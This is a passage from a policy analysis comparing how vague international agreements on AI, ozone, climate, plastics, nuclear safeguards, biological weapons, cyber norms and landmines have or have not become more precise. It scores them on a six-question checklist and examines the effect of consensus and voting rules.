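The US–China statements also don't show whether their vagueness comes from the veto or from the power of the two governments that hold it. Those governments are the two strongest in AI, and each could refuse detailed limits under any rule of adoption. The A Coruña text is better evidence on this question because neither power signed it and no government could veto it, yet it still contains nothing an outsider could measure. Governments without the largest AI industries may also want to keep their militaries' options open.

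### A short statement as a way to open talks

Vague wording may be a reasonable start if the two governments intend to add specifics later. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told Wu that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management suggested an effort to make stable relations last beyond the two leaders' personal diplomacy. In September the two sides also agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries.

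There is some evidence that China wanted more detail. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, cites people close to the Chinese negotiators who said that time had been very short in September and that the two countries planned to discuss specifics in November. The article suggests that the two countries define a "major risk" and serious loss of control over a model, then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what to do if one side fails to report. These proposals would answer most of the checklist questions the September agreement left open.

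Bessent's agenda only partly overlapped with this. In a speech on 10 November, he spoke of the alert channel and of exchanging methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. Exchanging methods is useful, but it does not oblige either government to use them. The Chinese article also called for more countries to have a voice in AI governance, which would be difficult to reconcile with Trump's opposition to global rules.

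American and Chinese officials held their governments' first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Lima statement on nuclear weapons followed six months later, but Biden left office in January 2025 without a second round of talks. Trump and Xi have another chance to add detail when they meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December 2026, though the earlier attempt is a reason for caution.

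## Environmental treaties that began vague

Governments that accept a loose text often expect to add detail later. The usual precedent is the effort to protect the ozone layer, which absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. In 1985 governments promised only to take suitable measures to protect it, and by 1996 rich countries had given up nearly all use of the chemicals that damage it most. The climate treaties also began with a loose promise, in 1992. Governments agreed on exact national targets in 1997 but later replaced them with pledges that each government writes for itself.

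### How the ozone rules tightened

The Vienna Convention of 1985 is a framework convention, a treaty that sets general aims and leaves specific duties to later protocols. Its general duty, set out in *Article 2* (UN Environment Programme), requires parties to take "appropriate measures" against activities likely to harm the ozone layer. The duty doesn't specify any chemical, limit or date. Negotiators had also tried to agree on limits for chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. They failed, but resolved to keep negotiating, aiming for a protocol by 1987.

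The Montreal Protocol met that deadline. UNEP's *Article 2*, as adopted in 1987, limited CFCs and halons (used in fire extinguishers). Governments then tightened those limits twice in five years. The percentages in the table show how much a country could still consume, relative to its 1986 level for CFCs and halons and its 1989 level for the other two chemicals.

| Chemical | Montreal, 1987 | London, 1990 | Copenhagen, 1992 |
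|---|---|---|---|
| Main CFCs | 100% from mid-1989, 80% from mid-1993, 50% from mid-1998 | 50% in 1995, 15% in 1997, zero in 2000 | 25% in 1994, zero in 1996 |
| Halons | 100% from 1992 | 50% in 1995, zero in 2000 | Zero in 1994 |
| Carbon tetrachloride | No limit | 15% in 1995, zero in 2000 | 15% in 1995, zero in 1996 |
| Methyl chloroform | No limit | 100% in 1993, 70% in 1995, 30% in 2000, zero in 2005 | 50% in 1994, zero in 1996 |

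UNEP's *Annex I* contains the London schedule for CFCs and halons. Developing countries that used little of these chemicals had ten extra years to comply. India Environment Portal's *Anxiety helps hasten ozone safety deadlines* attributes the Copenhagen dates to reports that the ozone layer was thinning faster than before.

The Vienna Convention's duty scores 1 on the precision checklist because it states who must act. The Montreal Protocol's 1987 limits score 4. By the end of 1992 the Protocol scored 6, because governments had also set up a committee to examine breaches and approved a list of possible responses, including suspending a country's rights under the treaty.

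The largest single gain in precision, from 1 to 4, came in a protocol that governments adopted by consensus. However, a country that disliked the limits could stay out, as China and India did at first.

### Adjustment by vote

The parties to the Montreal Protocol made later changes to its CFC and halon limits through a procedure called adjustment, which some writers want to copy for AI. Parties can use it to change the size and timing of cuts in chemicals that the Protocol already controls. They must base the decision on expert assessments, and the secretariat must circulate the proposal at least six months before the meeting where they consider it.

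Under the current wording in UNEP's *Article 2*, parties must first make every effort to reach consensus on an adjustment. If they have exhausted those efforts, they may vote "as a last resort". The adjustment then needs two-thirds of the parties present and voting, including a majority of the developing countries entitled to extra time and a majority of all the other parties. Once adopted, it binds every party, including those that opposed it, without ratification, and normally takes effect six months after formal notice.

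Suppose 110 developing countries and 40 other countries vote, and a proposal needs 100 votes, including a majority of each group. If 100 developing countries and none of the others support it, it fails. If 60 developing countries and all 40 of the others support it, it passes.

In 1987 the two-thirds majority had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals. This gave the largest consumers, the United States and the European Community, much more influence than small countries. The London meeting replaced this requirement with the majorities in both groups, as UNEP's *Annex II* records. It did so by amendment, a separate and slower procedure.

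Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The London meeting's new limits on CFCs and halons needed no amendment and bound every party by March 1991. Its limits on carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform, which did need one, entered into force in August 1992, and only for countries that had ratified it. The Copenhagen meeting added further chemicals by an amendment that entered into force on 14 June 1994, according to the United Nations' *Treaty Series* (1994), more than 18 months after its adoption.

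Governments have adopted every adjustment by consensus, without ever using the vote. The reserve vote at Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty conferences has never decided an outcome either, and the possibility of using it seems to restrain nobody. The threat of a vote may matter more under the Protocol because an ozone adjustment binds even governments that voted against it, unless they leave, whereas a government can largely ignore a conference document it voted against. The prospect of being bound may persuade an objector to compromise, as in the example of the five governments. But with no votes to study, it is hard to tell how much the threat of one has achieved.

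Two groups of CFC substitutes allow a rough comparison between adjustments and amendments. In 2007 governments used an adjustment to bring forward the phase-out of HCFCs by about ten years, within months of the first proposals. HFCs were not yet in the Protocol, so controlling them required an amendment. Micronesia and Mauritius proposed one in 2009, but India and others resisted, and governments did not adopt it until 2016. The procedure only partly explains the difference in speed, because HFCs warm the climate without destroying ozone, and some governments doubted that an ozone treaty should cover them.

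### Other reasons the ozone treaty worked

Relatively few companies made CFCs. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's supply, announced in 1988 that it would stop. When governments set the first limits, many uses had no good substitute, and companies expected replacements to be expensive. The prospect of stricter limits gave companies a reason to invest in substitutes, so the substitutes were partly a result of the Montreal Protocol as well as a cause of its success.

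The Protocol also gave countries economic reasons to join. From 1990, parties had to ban imports of CFCs and halons from countries outside the treaty, and from 1993 they had to ban exports to those countries. The London amendment created the Multilateral Fund to pay the agreed extra costs of compliance for developing countries. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after governments had agreed to the fund. The trade bans and the fund probably did more than the voting rule to bring in the countries whose use of CFCs was set to grow.

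The science also became clearer. British researchers reported the ozone hole over Antarctica two months after governments adopted the Vienna Convention, and by 1988 scientists had strong evidence that CFCs were the main cause. But governments had agreed on exact limits in 1987, before most of that evidence was available, so this history only partly supports the idea that rules stay vague while governments are uncertain.

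The first limits may also have required little of countries. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that countries' cuts in the late 1980s were consistent with what they would have done voluntarily. This objection applies less to the complete phase-outs that followed. The adjustment procedure probably made those phase-outs faster and ensured that they covered every party, but it cannot explain why so many governments wanted them.

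### Climate targets become exact, then voluntary

The UN climate convention of 1992 called for certain listed developed countries to adopt policies "with the aim of returning individually or jointly to their 1990 levels" of emissions. The end of the decade is mentioned in a different paragraph, and no sentence links that date to the 1990 levels, so a government could deny that it had promised to return to them by 2000. The United States had opposed a firm target.

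The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set a binding emissions limit for each developed country for 2008–2012. The European Union had to cut emissions by 8 percent from 1990 levels, the United States by 7 percent and Japan by 6 percent, while Australia could increase its emissions by 8 percent. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, every country must submit a pledge every five years but decides what the pledge contains.

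| Question | Convention, 1992 | Kyoto, with its later compliance rules | Paris: national pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act? | Listed developed countries (1) | Listed developed countries (1) | Every party (1) |
| What must they do? | Adopt policies with an "aim" (0) | Keep emissions within a limit (1) | Submit a pledge (1) |
| Above what threshold? | 1990 levels (1) | A set percentage of base-year emissions (1) | Each party chooses (0) |
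| By when? | No clear date for the aim (0) | 2008–2012 (1) | Every five years (1) |
| Who checks? | Nobody rules on compliance (0) | Expert reviewers and a committee (1) | A committee, on whether the pledge arrived (1) |
| What follows a breach? | Nothing (0) | The next limit falls by 1.3 times the excess (1) | No penalty (0) |
| Score | 2 | 6 | 4 |

Governments adopted all three texts by consensus, so the veto this gave each government cannot explain why Kyoto is much more precise than the other two. Kyoto set individual emissions targets for developed countries and no limits for developing countries. The United States never ratified the Protocol, and Canada withdrew before it could face a penalty.

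Kyoto was also hard to update. Governments agreed on new limits for 2013–2020 in an amendment at Doha in 2012, but ratification was so slow that the amendment entered into force only on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered. The London adjustment on CFCs had taken about eight months to enter into force.

The Paris Agreement includes almost every country, partly because it requires less of them. In the final draft, Article 4.4 said that developed countries "shall" continue to lead by setting economy-wide targets for absolute emissions cuts. The American delegation objected because a new binding duty might have required approval by the US Senate, which was very unlikely to approve it. The secretariat then read out a change from "shall" to "should" among several technical corrections, and the conference adopted the agreement. Nicaragua's delegate, who objected to other parts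 of the text, did not get to speak until after the adoption.

One government clearly changed one word here, but several explanations fit. The United States had a veto, it was too powerful for the others to ignore, and it wanted the change because of the original verb's legal force. The new verb made the sentence less binding but no less clear about the kind of target. The concession helped secure American participation, though the United States has since left the agreement twice.

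### Why the climate talks have no voting rule

The climate convention requires its parties to adopt their rules of procedure by consensus. At their first conference, in Berlin in 1995, Saudi Arabia and other oil producers refused to accept voting on substantive decisions. At every conference since, the parties have applied all of their draft rules except the one on voting. They decide by consensus because they have never agreed on an alternative.

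In 2011, Papua New Guinea and Mexico proposed adding a voting procedure to the convention itself. If consensus failed, three-quarters of the parties voting could adopt such an amendment, but it would bind only governments that accepted it. Goodfellow (2026) reports in *The COP we need* that the proposal was still on hold when the COP31 climate conference opened in Antalya, Turkey, on 9 November 2026.

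Chairs have sometimes adopted decisions despite a country's objection. At the 2010 UN climate talks in Cancún, Bolivia formally objected to a package of decisions that it considered too weak. The Mexican chair, Patricia Espinosa, replied that consensus did not mean unanimity or give one country a veto, and declared the package adopted. This was not consensus by the usual definition, and it did not make the text stricter, since Bolivia wanted deeper emissions cuts. A chair would find it much harder to overrule the United States, China or Saudi Arabia, so this flexibility tends to favour powerful countries.

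Russia objected when a chair rushed decisions through at Doha in 2012, and the next year it helped block two weeks of preparatory talks until governments discussed how they make decisions. Decision-making was still on the agenda in Antalya, where governments failed to agree on it and carried it forward to the next conference.

At the 2021 Glasgow conference, a late objection made a clear phrase vague. The draft called for a "phase-out", or complete end, of coal power whose emissions are not captured. India, with support from China, secured "phasedown" instead. Goodfellow (2026) notes in *Chris Bowen should put COP voting reform on the table* that the final text also set no deadline. A country can therefore claim to comply after almost any reduction.

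### The collapse in Antalya

On 21 November 2026, governments in Geneva accepted a weak mandate on autonomous weapons. The next day in Antalya, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026), the EU, the United Kingdom and several countries vulnerable to climate change refused an "Antalya pact" that made no clear reference to curbing fossil fuels. *The COP We Need #6* (Goodfellow, 2026) reports that the draft had recalled a 2023 decision "in its entirety". That decision called for "transitioning away from fossil fuels", so the draft referred to the disputed words without repeating them.

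Rejecting the pact did less harm than rejecting the Geneva mandate would have done. The Paris Agreement remained in force, and governments adopted many other decisions at the same conference. The weapons talks would have had no agreed next step without a new mandate. Governments are probably more willing to refuse a vague text when they already have a treaty to rely on.

A majority vote might not have produced a stronger text. In *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, Chatterjee and Kung (2026) blame the EU for the collapse. They write for the Third World Network, an advocacy group that often supports developing countries' positions. Their unnamed sources say that the EU claimed 130 countries supported including a plan to move away from fossil fuels, but that groups containing more than 100 developing countries did not support it. The two counts cannot both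 be right, because the convention has fewer than 200 parties.

Panama had demanded a way to adopt decisions by simple majority when consensus fails, and former US vice president Al Gore called for a supermajority rule, according to EconoTimes' *Al Gore Seeks a New Voting Threshold for COP31 Climate Decisions* (2026). On 3 December the UN's climate secretariat announced changes to how it supports the talks, including more advice to the host governments. The changes left the consensus requirement in place, according to The Straits Times' *UN climate body sets out reforms after collapse of COP31 talks* (2026).

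In a 2016 review of research on majority voting in the climate talks, Luke Kemp concluded that voting would make decisions faster and more ambitious. The ozone treaty suggests that the effect of voting would also depend on what a decision can impose on the countries that lose the vote. Each government writes its own Paris pledge, so a vote on a conference text would not set a new target for China or Saudi Arabia. A vote could settle how countries must present their pledges, which would at least make them easier to compare. Governments again failed to agree on guidance for presenting pledges in Antalya.

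Outside the formal talks, around 80 countries instead signed up in Antalya to a precise global target of getting 35 percent of final energy use from electricity by 2035. However, the target does not specify how much each country must contribute.

### Have the national pledges tightened?

Under the Paris Agreement, each new pledge is supposed to go further than the last. Recent evidence suggests the latest pledges have done little to reduce expected warming. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), by a group that assesses governments' climate policies, estimates that warming will reach 2.6°C by 2100 if governments meet their targets for 2030 and 2035. This estimate did not change after the round of pledges for 2035 closed. The group estimates 2.7°C under current policies, slightly more than it estimated from 2021 to 2024.

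If governments also keep their longer-term promises, projected warming falls to 2.1°C, down from 2.2°C in the projection a year earlier. But keeping those promises depends on later governments. A target can also be precise but require little. When a target allows more emissions than Climate Action Tracker already expects under current policies, it uses the expected emissions instead.

According to UNEP's annual assessment, reproduced in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), around two-thirds of countries had submitted new pledges. If carried out in full, these would cut global emissions by 11–15 percent between 2025 and 2035. Returning warming to 1.5°C by 2100 after exceeding it would need a cut of 45 percent. UNEP also finds evidence that climate policies reduce emissions, and that solar and wind power have grown faster than even optimistic forecasts predicted. It is hard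 to know how much of that progress the Paris Agreement caused, since solar panels and wind turbines also became much cheaper.

### The plastics talks

In 2022 governments agreed on a fairly ambitious mandate to negotiate a binding treaty covering the full life cycle of plastics. They aimed to finish by the end of 2024, but meetings in Busan in 2024 and Geneva in 2025 ended without agreement (Jendrischik 2026, *Plastikabkommen*). The next round is due in March 2027.

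The draft rules for the plastics treaty talks allow a two-thirds vote on substantive matters if consensus fails. In Paris in 2023, Saudi Arabia, Russia, China and others objected to that rule, and the dispute took up much of the first two days. Governments finally recorded their disagreement and moved on, and they do not appear to have settled the question since. The current chair, Julio Cordano of Chile, still seeks a treaty that "everybody can accept", according to KSL's *Plastics treaty chair seeks common ground as countries divided over plastic-production limits*.

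About 100 countries want the treaty to address growing plastic production, while the United States, Saudi Arabia and other oil producers oppose any limit on it. In December 2026 Cordano published a guide for negotiators with optional wording that would exclude either production or only production levels from the treaty. Either option would narrow the treaty without making it vague.

The guide also states, more ambiguously, that the treaty would not regulate "hydrocarbons and their derivatives". Most plastics are made from oil and gas, so a government could read this as exempting plastic itself. Cordano says that plastic products do not count as derivatives in this context. Unless the treaty adopts his definition, an oil producer could later argue that plastic is exempt.

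The guide is not an agreed draft, and delegates can still change or delete any of it. CNA's *Plastic treaty talks chair sees deal possible in March* (2026) reports that Cordano thinks they could reach a deal at the next round, in Nairobi. So far, the veto has produced more delay than vagueness, because the countries that want limits on production have refused to settle for a treaty on waste alone and the oil producers have not accepted limits.

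### How often do framework conventions tighten?

Nobody seems to have published a count of how often framework conventions lead to stricter protocols. A researcher could attempt one with the University of Oregon's database of environmental agreements, which lists treaties, protocols and amendments separately. They would need to include conventions that never led to a protocol, and separate protocols that tightened an existing duty from those that only added a new subject.

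Without such a study, people can easily give too much weight to ozone because it is the best-known success. A 1979 European convention on air pollution has gained eight protocols, and a 1976 convention on the Mediterranean has gained seven. But the UN convention on desertification gained none in its first thirty years. In 1992 governments also adopted a non-binding statement of principles on forests, which many of them hoped would lead to a treaty, but no global forest treaty followed.

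Even a new protocol may change little. In 1999 governments adopted a protocol on liability for damage from hazardous waste, but 25 years later it still had too few ratifications to enter into force. The air pollution convention's 1985 protocol did enter into force and required its parties to cut sulphur emissions by 30 percent by 1993. Countries that joined made large cuts, but when Evan Ringquist and Tatiana Kostadinova accounted for countries having chosen whether to join, in a 2005 study, they found no detectable effect of the protocol itself.

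## Arms control and cyber agreements that began vague

Governments have also made loose arms control agreements that they hoped to tighten later, with results as varied as those of environmental treaties. Nuclear inspectors gained much stronger powers in 1997, about 25 years after governments wrote the first standard inspection agreement. The ban on biological weapons still has no inspectors, and the UN's norms for state conduct in cyberspace remain voluntary and loosely worded. In other cases, supporters of stricter rules gave up on consensus forums. They wrote a landmine ban outside them and took a nuclear test ban and an arms trade treaty to the General Assembly for a vote.

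### Nuclear safeguards, tightened from within

Under the NPT, countries without nuclear weapons must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they are not diverting nuclear material into weapons. The agency's Board of Governors approved a model agreement for these checks, called safeguards, by consensus in 1971. Its opening paragraphs cover all the nuclear material in a country's peaceful activities, but *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010) explains that the detailed procedures were much narrower. On routine visits, inspectors could go only to agreed points inside facilities that the government had declared.

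The agency could ask for a "special inspection" elsewhere if its information was "not adequate for it to fulfill its responsibilities". The agreement did not define "adequate", and officials came to see such a request as a confrontation that needed a compelling case. Until 1992, a government could also wait to describe a new plant until 180 days before bringing in nuclear material, so it could build the entire plant in secret without yet breaking the agreement.

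After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found a secret nuclear weapons programme in Iraq, an NPT member. Some of the work took place in buildings next to those the IAEA was inspecting. The agency first tightened what it could under existing agreements. From 1992 it asked for plant designs much earlier, and in 1995 its Board accepted environmental sampling, in which inspectors collect dust, soil or water that may carry traces of undeclared work. Wider access needed new legal authority, so on 15 May 1997 the Board approved a model Additional Protocol.

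| Subject | Agreements of the 1970s | Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Declared sites | Agreed points, on routine visits | Any place on the site, at 24 hours' notice, or two hours or less during a visit |
| Other locations | Special inspections only | Any location the agency names, to take environmental samples |
| Research without nuclear material | No report until shortly before material arrived | Description and location of government-backed research |
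| Uranium mines and nuclear waste | Mostly outside the checks | Information and access |
| Future plans | No report | Approved plans for the next ten years |

Some of the new wording is still loose. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (1997) allows a government that cannot open a location outside a declared site to make "every reasonable effort" to satisfy the agency in another way, such as sampling nearby. Drafters also gave up some of the agency's proposals. Governments must report exports of specialised nuclear equipment but have to confirm imports only when the agency asks. The list of equipment covered by these rules excludes items with both nuclear and ordinary uses.

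Representatives of 61 states worked from a chairman's rolling text, as the CCW's expert group later did, and finished in nine months. Rosenthal and colleagues attribute the speed to five years of earlier study, in which the agency's staff tested new methods and wrote the first draft. They also consider American leadership essential. Iraq, which had the most reason to object, had just lost a war and could not influence the discussions.

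Countries without nuclear weapons wanted the nuclear powers to share the burden. The United States agreed to all the measures, while China and Russia agreed only to those that concerned their dealings with non-nuclear countries. President George W. Bush later told the Senate that American acceptance would "greatly strengthen our ability to promote universal adoption" (Hirsch 2004).

As with the Montreal Protocol on ozone, a government could allow the Additional Protocol to be adopted without joining it, though a country with a full safeguards agreement must accept every measure if it joins. According to the IAEA's *Additional Protocol*, 141 states had protocols in force in March 2023. Iran signed one in 2003 but never ratified it, and stopped applying it in 2021. The stronger rules therefore cover most countries but not Iran, whose nuclear activities have since caused the most concern.

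### Biological weapons, still without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 suffered much the same shock as nuclear safeguards, at about the same time. UN inspections after the Gulf War exposed a biological weapons programme in Iraq, and in 1992 Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to offensive work in the Soviet Union. Governments responded by negotiating a protocol on compliance but never adopted it.

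The Convention bans germs and toxins in types and amounts that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective, or other peaceful purposes". A laboratory growing anthrax may be testing a vaccine or preparing an attack, so an outsider has to judge its purpose. This wording has the advantage of covering germs that nobody could make in 1972, but the Convention appoints no one to judge a laboratory's purpose. A government can complain to the UN Security Council, where Russia, China and the United States each have a veto.

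Negotiations on the protocol began in 1995 under a consensus rule. According to NTI, a non-profit security organisation, the draft included random visits to check what governments had declared and investigations of suspected violations. On 25 July 2001 the United States said it could not support the text "even with changes". Whitehair and Brugger report in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* that the American delegation argued inspections could expose the secrets of US companies and biodefence laboratories while having almost no chance of catching violations.

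An official close to the talks told Whitehair and Brugger that no other country opposed the protocol. *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference*, by Pearson, Dando and Sims, counts statements on behalf of more than 50 of the roughly 55 negotiating states in favour of using the chairman's text as the basis for a final deal. This support may have been weaker than it looked, because reports since April had suggested that the United States would refuse, so a government with doubts could praise the text and expect the Americans to block it.

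Ward (2004) argues in *The BWC Protocol* that the talks would have failed anyway, because Iran and others wanted the protocol to weaken controls on exports of biological equipment and could use the consensus rule to block agreement until it did. This is a prediction, since the final round never took place, but these governments did make those demands. Most governments were unwilling to go on without the United States, and they could not agree on a report because they disagreed about whether it should blame the Americans. Meier reports in *Bare-Bones Multilateralism at the BWC* that the United States demanded an end to the protocol negotiations at the review conference later that year, and that governments adjourned for 11 months to avoid a breakdown.

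Ward also describes an attempt to weaken the Convention by making it more precise. Russia proposed defining more than a dozen of its terms and setting quantities of each germ below which a laboratory would count as compliant. These changes would have raised the Convention's score on the precision checklist, but a government could then have developed a weapon with slightly less than the limit and cited the limit in its defence. The Convention's vaguer test of purpose would have prohibited that weapon, at least on paper.

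Governments returned to the subject in 2022, when they set up a working group that also decides by consensus. Its last scheduled session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026. By the end of August, delegates had agreed on 93.5 percent of the text of its draft report, formally or informally, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The remaining passages are the hardest, and the agreed paragraphs lapse if the whole report fails.

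Even a successful report from the working group would not create inspections. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) describes plans for one body to advise on science, another to help poorer countries, and a further working group to discuss verification. Iran and Russia have raised objections in recent sessions, and in August the United States questioned whether any verification arrangements should be "legally-binding". The Italian ambassador, who chaired the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement in December "the whole process risks imploding". Some delegates have privately begun to ask whether another forum would work better.

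Delegates did remove one accidental ambiguity in August. In 2011 governments had asked for reports "biannually", which can mean twice a year or every two years. Delegates could easily fix the English because the versions in the other five official languages all had "every two years" and nobody had an interest in keeping it unclear.

### Cyber norms, repeated for ten years

In 2015 a UN group of experts from 20 countries recommended 11 voluntary norms for how states should behave in cyberspace. One is that a state should not deliberately damage another country's critical infrastructure in breach of international law. But governments disagree about how international law applies to cyberattacks, and each country decides which infrastructure counts as critical. If hackers working for a government shut down a port's computers for a day, it is unclear whether that government has broken the norm.

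The norms became slightly clearer in 2021, when a second group of experts added explanations. For example, a government that learns of an attack from its territory should take reasonable steps to stop it, but need not monitor all internet activity within its borders. The General Assembly had voted in 2018 to create two rival groups on the subject, one proposed by Russia and the other by the United States. The votes let each side start its own talks without settling what the norms meant.

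In July 2025 a working group open to all UN members adopted a final report by consensus. The official text, the United Nations' *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications* (2025), reaffirms the 11 norms, but it does not seem to have made any of them more precise. Digital Watch's *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism* compares the drafts and finds several changes in the other direction:

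| Earlier draft | Final report |
|---|---|
| Adopt a checklist of practical steps for carrying out the norms | Keep discussing the checklist |
| Detailed proposals on norms | A shorter list with fewer technical details |
| Specific sectors named as critical infrastructure | No list of sectors |
| A test for when a cyberattack counts as a use of force | No test |

Russia and Iran opposed adopting the checklist, saying that governments had not fully discussed it. Russia, Iran and Cuba, among others, also wanted the use-of-force test removed. Western governments shortened the text too. They wanted to carry out the existing norms before writing new ones, while Russia wanted binding rules, so each side had a reason to cut the other's proposals.

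The report therefore fell short of what many governments had accepted. Canada complained that it failed to capture the agreement on international law that had "become clear in the room". Digital Watch's *Agenda item 5* (2025) records this complaint in slightly different words. The chair had refused to reopen the text that day because he feared one change would lead to many. ORF America's *Rare UN Consensus and Progress on Cybersecurity* judges the report watered down on implementing the norms, but calls the agreement a breakthrough given how deep the disputes were.

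The report is much more exact about meetings. It created a permanent body, the Global Mechanism, with yearly sessions, two specialist groups and a review conference every five years. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* points out that a permanent body can take up new threats but lacks the final deadline that pushed governments towards agreement in the past. The body also inherited the consensus rule. Any one government can bar an outside organisation without giving a reason, and governments barred 50 of the first 92 applicants, including technical experts. The EU now wants to improve the checklist, according to Digital Watch's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky*.

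### Taking a treaty to another forum

The landmine ban began with a text that was already precise. In May 1996 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed by consensus to stricter rules on antipersonnel mines. The mines had to register on a metal detector at least as strongly as 8 grams of iron. Outside marked and guarded areas, at least 90 percent had to destroy themselves within 30 days. Governments could defer some of these requirements for nine years.

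Many governments objected that armies could still use the mines. In October 1996 Canada invited them to return to Ottawa within 14 months to sign a complete ban, which they drafted outside the CCW. The final conference, in Oslo, could settle disputes by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for a delay and an exception for Korea, and withdrew when it got neither. In December 1997, 122 states signed the Ottawa Convention. It requires each member to destroy its stocks within four years and clear its minefields within ten, though members can get more time for clearance. This was a much deeper commitment than the one negotiated in the CCW, although the CCW text had not been vague.

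Supporters of the other two treaties finished drafting in a consensus forum and moved only when somebody blocked adoption.

| Treaty | Who blocked consensus | Vote in the General Assembly | Voted against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test ban | India, August 1996 | 158 to 3, with 5 abstaining, on 10 September 1996 | Bhutan, India, Libya |
| Arms Trade Treaty | Iran, North Korea and Syria, March 2013 | 154 to 3, with 23 abstaining, on 2 April 2013 | Iran, North Korea, Syria |

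India objected that the test ban treaty set no timetable for nuclear disarmament and could not take effect without India's ratification. Australia then took the text to the UN General Assembly. The Arms Trade Treaty moved there in only five days, and the United States voted for it even though it had insisted in 2009 that negotiators work by consensus. China, India and Russia abstained.

The votes saved both treaties but left their wording unchanged. The test ban prohibits any nuclear "explosion" but does not define the term. The United States interprets the ban as covering even a tiny self-sustaining chain reaction, and has accused Russia of tests that break that standard. The Arms Trade Treaty requires governments to refuse some exports if there is an "overriding" risk of serious harm, such as violations of the laws of war. Some governments take "overriding" to mean "substantial", while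 others could weigh the risk against benefits to peace and security.

### The cost of leaving objectors out

The test ban is still not in force after 30 years. Its supporters got around India's veto over adoption, but the treaty requires ratification by 44 named countries, including India, that had nuclear reactors when governments negotiated it. Any one of them can therefore block its entry into force. Nine ratifications are missing. India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

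The Ottawa Convention banning landmines needed only 40 ratifications, from any countries, and took effect in March 1999. The Arms Trade Treaty needed 50 and took effect in December 2014. But China, India, Pakistan, Russia and the United States never joined the landmine ban, and Russia and India remain outside the Arms Trade Treaty. The United States signed that treaty in 2013, but Donald Trump renounced the signature in 2019. China abstained in the vote to adopt the treaty but joined it in 2020.

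Russia's invasion of Ukraine has made the absence of major powers from the landmine ban a more serious problem. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the Ottawa Convention in December 2025, Finland left in January 2026 and Poland in February. All five border Russia, and they argued that they could not give up a weapon that Russia used freely. Norway also borders Russia but stayed in. Ukraine said in 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, although the treaty has no procedure for doing so.

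The weaker 1996 rules still bind all five departing countries, as well as China, India, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. The consensus text now sets a minimum for armies that reject the ban, which is a reason to keep a weak agreement in force after writing a stronger one elsewhere.

### Do these treaties change the conduct of non-members?

The test ban has the best record on this point. Countries carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1996 and have announced only a handful since. India and Pakistan tested in 1998 and then stopped, although neither has signed the treaty. North Korea carried out six tests between 2006 and 2017. The treaty's monitoring network, which measures underground shocks and samples the air for radioactive gas, is already operating and detected all six.

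However, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States had stopped testing by 1992, and France and China held their last tests months before the vote. The treaty itself therefore cannot have caused them to stop, although the negotiations put pressure on France and China to finish. Computer simulation also made tests less necessary. In October 2025 Trump said the United States would resume testing, but his energy secretary said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. It is hard to know how much of this restraint comes from the treaty and how much from fear that rivals would test too.

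The political scientist Adam Bower argued in a 2017 book that the landmine ban had changed the behaviour of some countries outside it. The United States, for example, announced in 2014 that it would stop using the mines except in Korea. The number of countries that make landmines has also fallen sharply since the 1990s, though many of the former producers joined the treaty.

American policy is weak evidence for a lasting effect. The United States banned exports of the mines in 1992, five years before the treaty. Trump loosened the limits on use in 2020, and Joe Biden restored them in 2022 but sent mines to Ukraine in 2024. Russia has laid huge numbers of mines in Ukraine. The withdrawals also support the warning by Downs and colleagues about good compliance records, since some countries may have found the ban easy to keep only while they saw little need for mines.

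### The precision checklist

The table lists which of the six questions each commitment answers clearly.

| Commitment | Questions answered | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Special nuclear inspections, 1971 | Who acts, what they do, who checks, what follows a breach | 4 |
| Access to declared nuclear sites, 1997 | All six | 6 |
| Biological weapons ban, 1972 | Who acts, what they do, by when | 3 |
| Cyber norm on critical infrastructure, 2015 and 2025 | Who acts | 1 |
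| Detectable landmines, 1996 | Who acts, what they do, threshold, by when | 4 |
| Destruction of landmine stocks, 1997 | The same four, and who checks | 5 |
| Nuclear test ban, 1996 | Who acts, what they do, who checks, what follows a breach | 4 |
| Refusal of risky arms exports, 2013 | Who acts, what they do, by when | 3 |

The scores for the two landmine texts differ by only one point, although one text regulates the weapon and the other bans it. The nuclear scores are for slightly different duties, but the gain is real because inspectors no longer have to prove that their information is inadequate before they can enter another building on a declared site.

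### Why only nuclear safeguards tightened from within

Four conditions help explain the different outcomes: a shock, a way to check compliance, a standing technical body, and a second forum that supporters can use.

| Agreement | Shock | Way to check | Technical body | Second forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards | Iraq, 1991 | Inspectors and sampling | IAEA | Not needed |
| Biological weapons | Iraq and Russia, early 1990s | Disputed | Only a small support office | Not used |
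| Cyber norms | Many attacks, no turning point | Disputed | None | Votes created rival groups |
| Landmines | Civilian casualties | National reports and possible missions | None | Ottawa talks |
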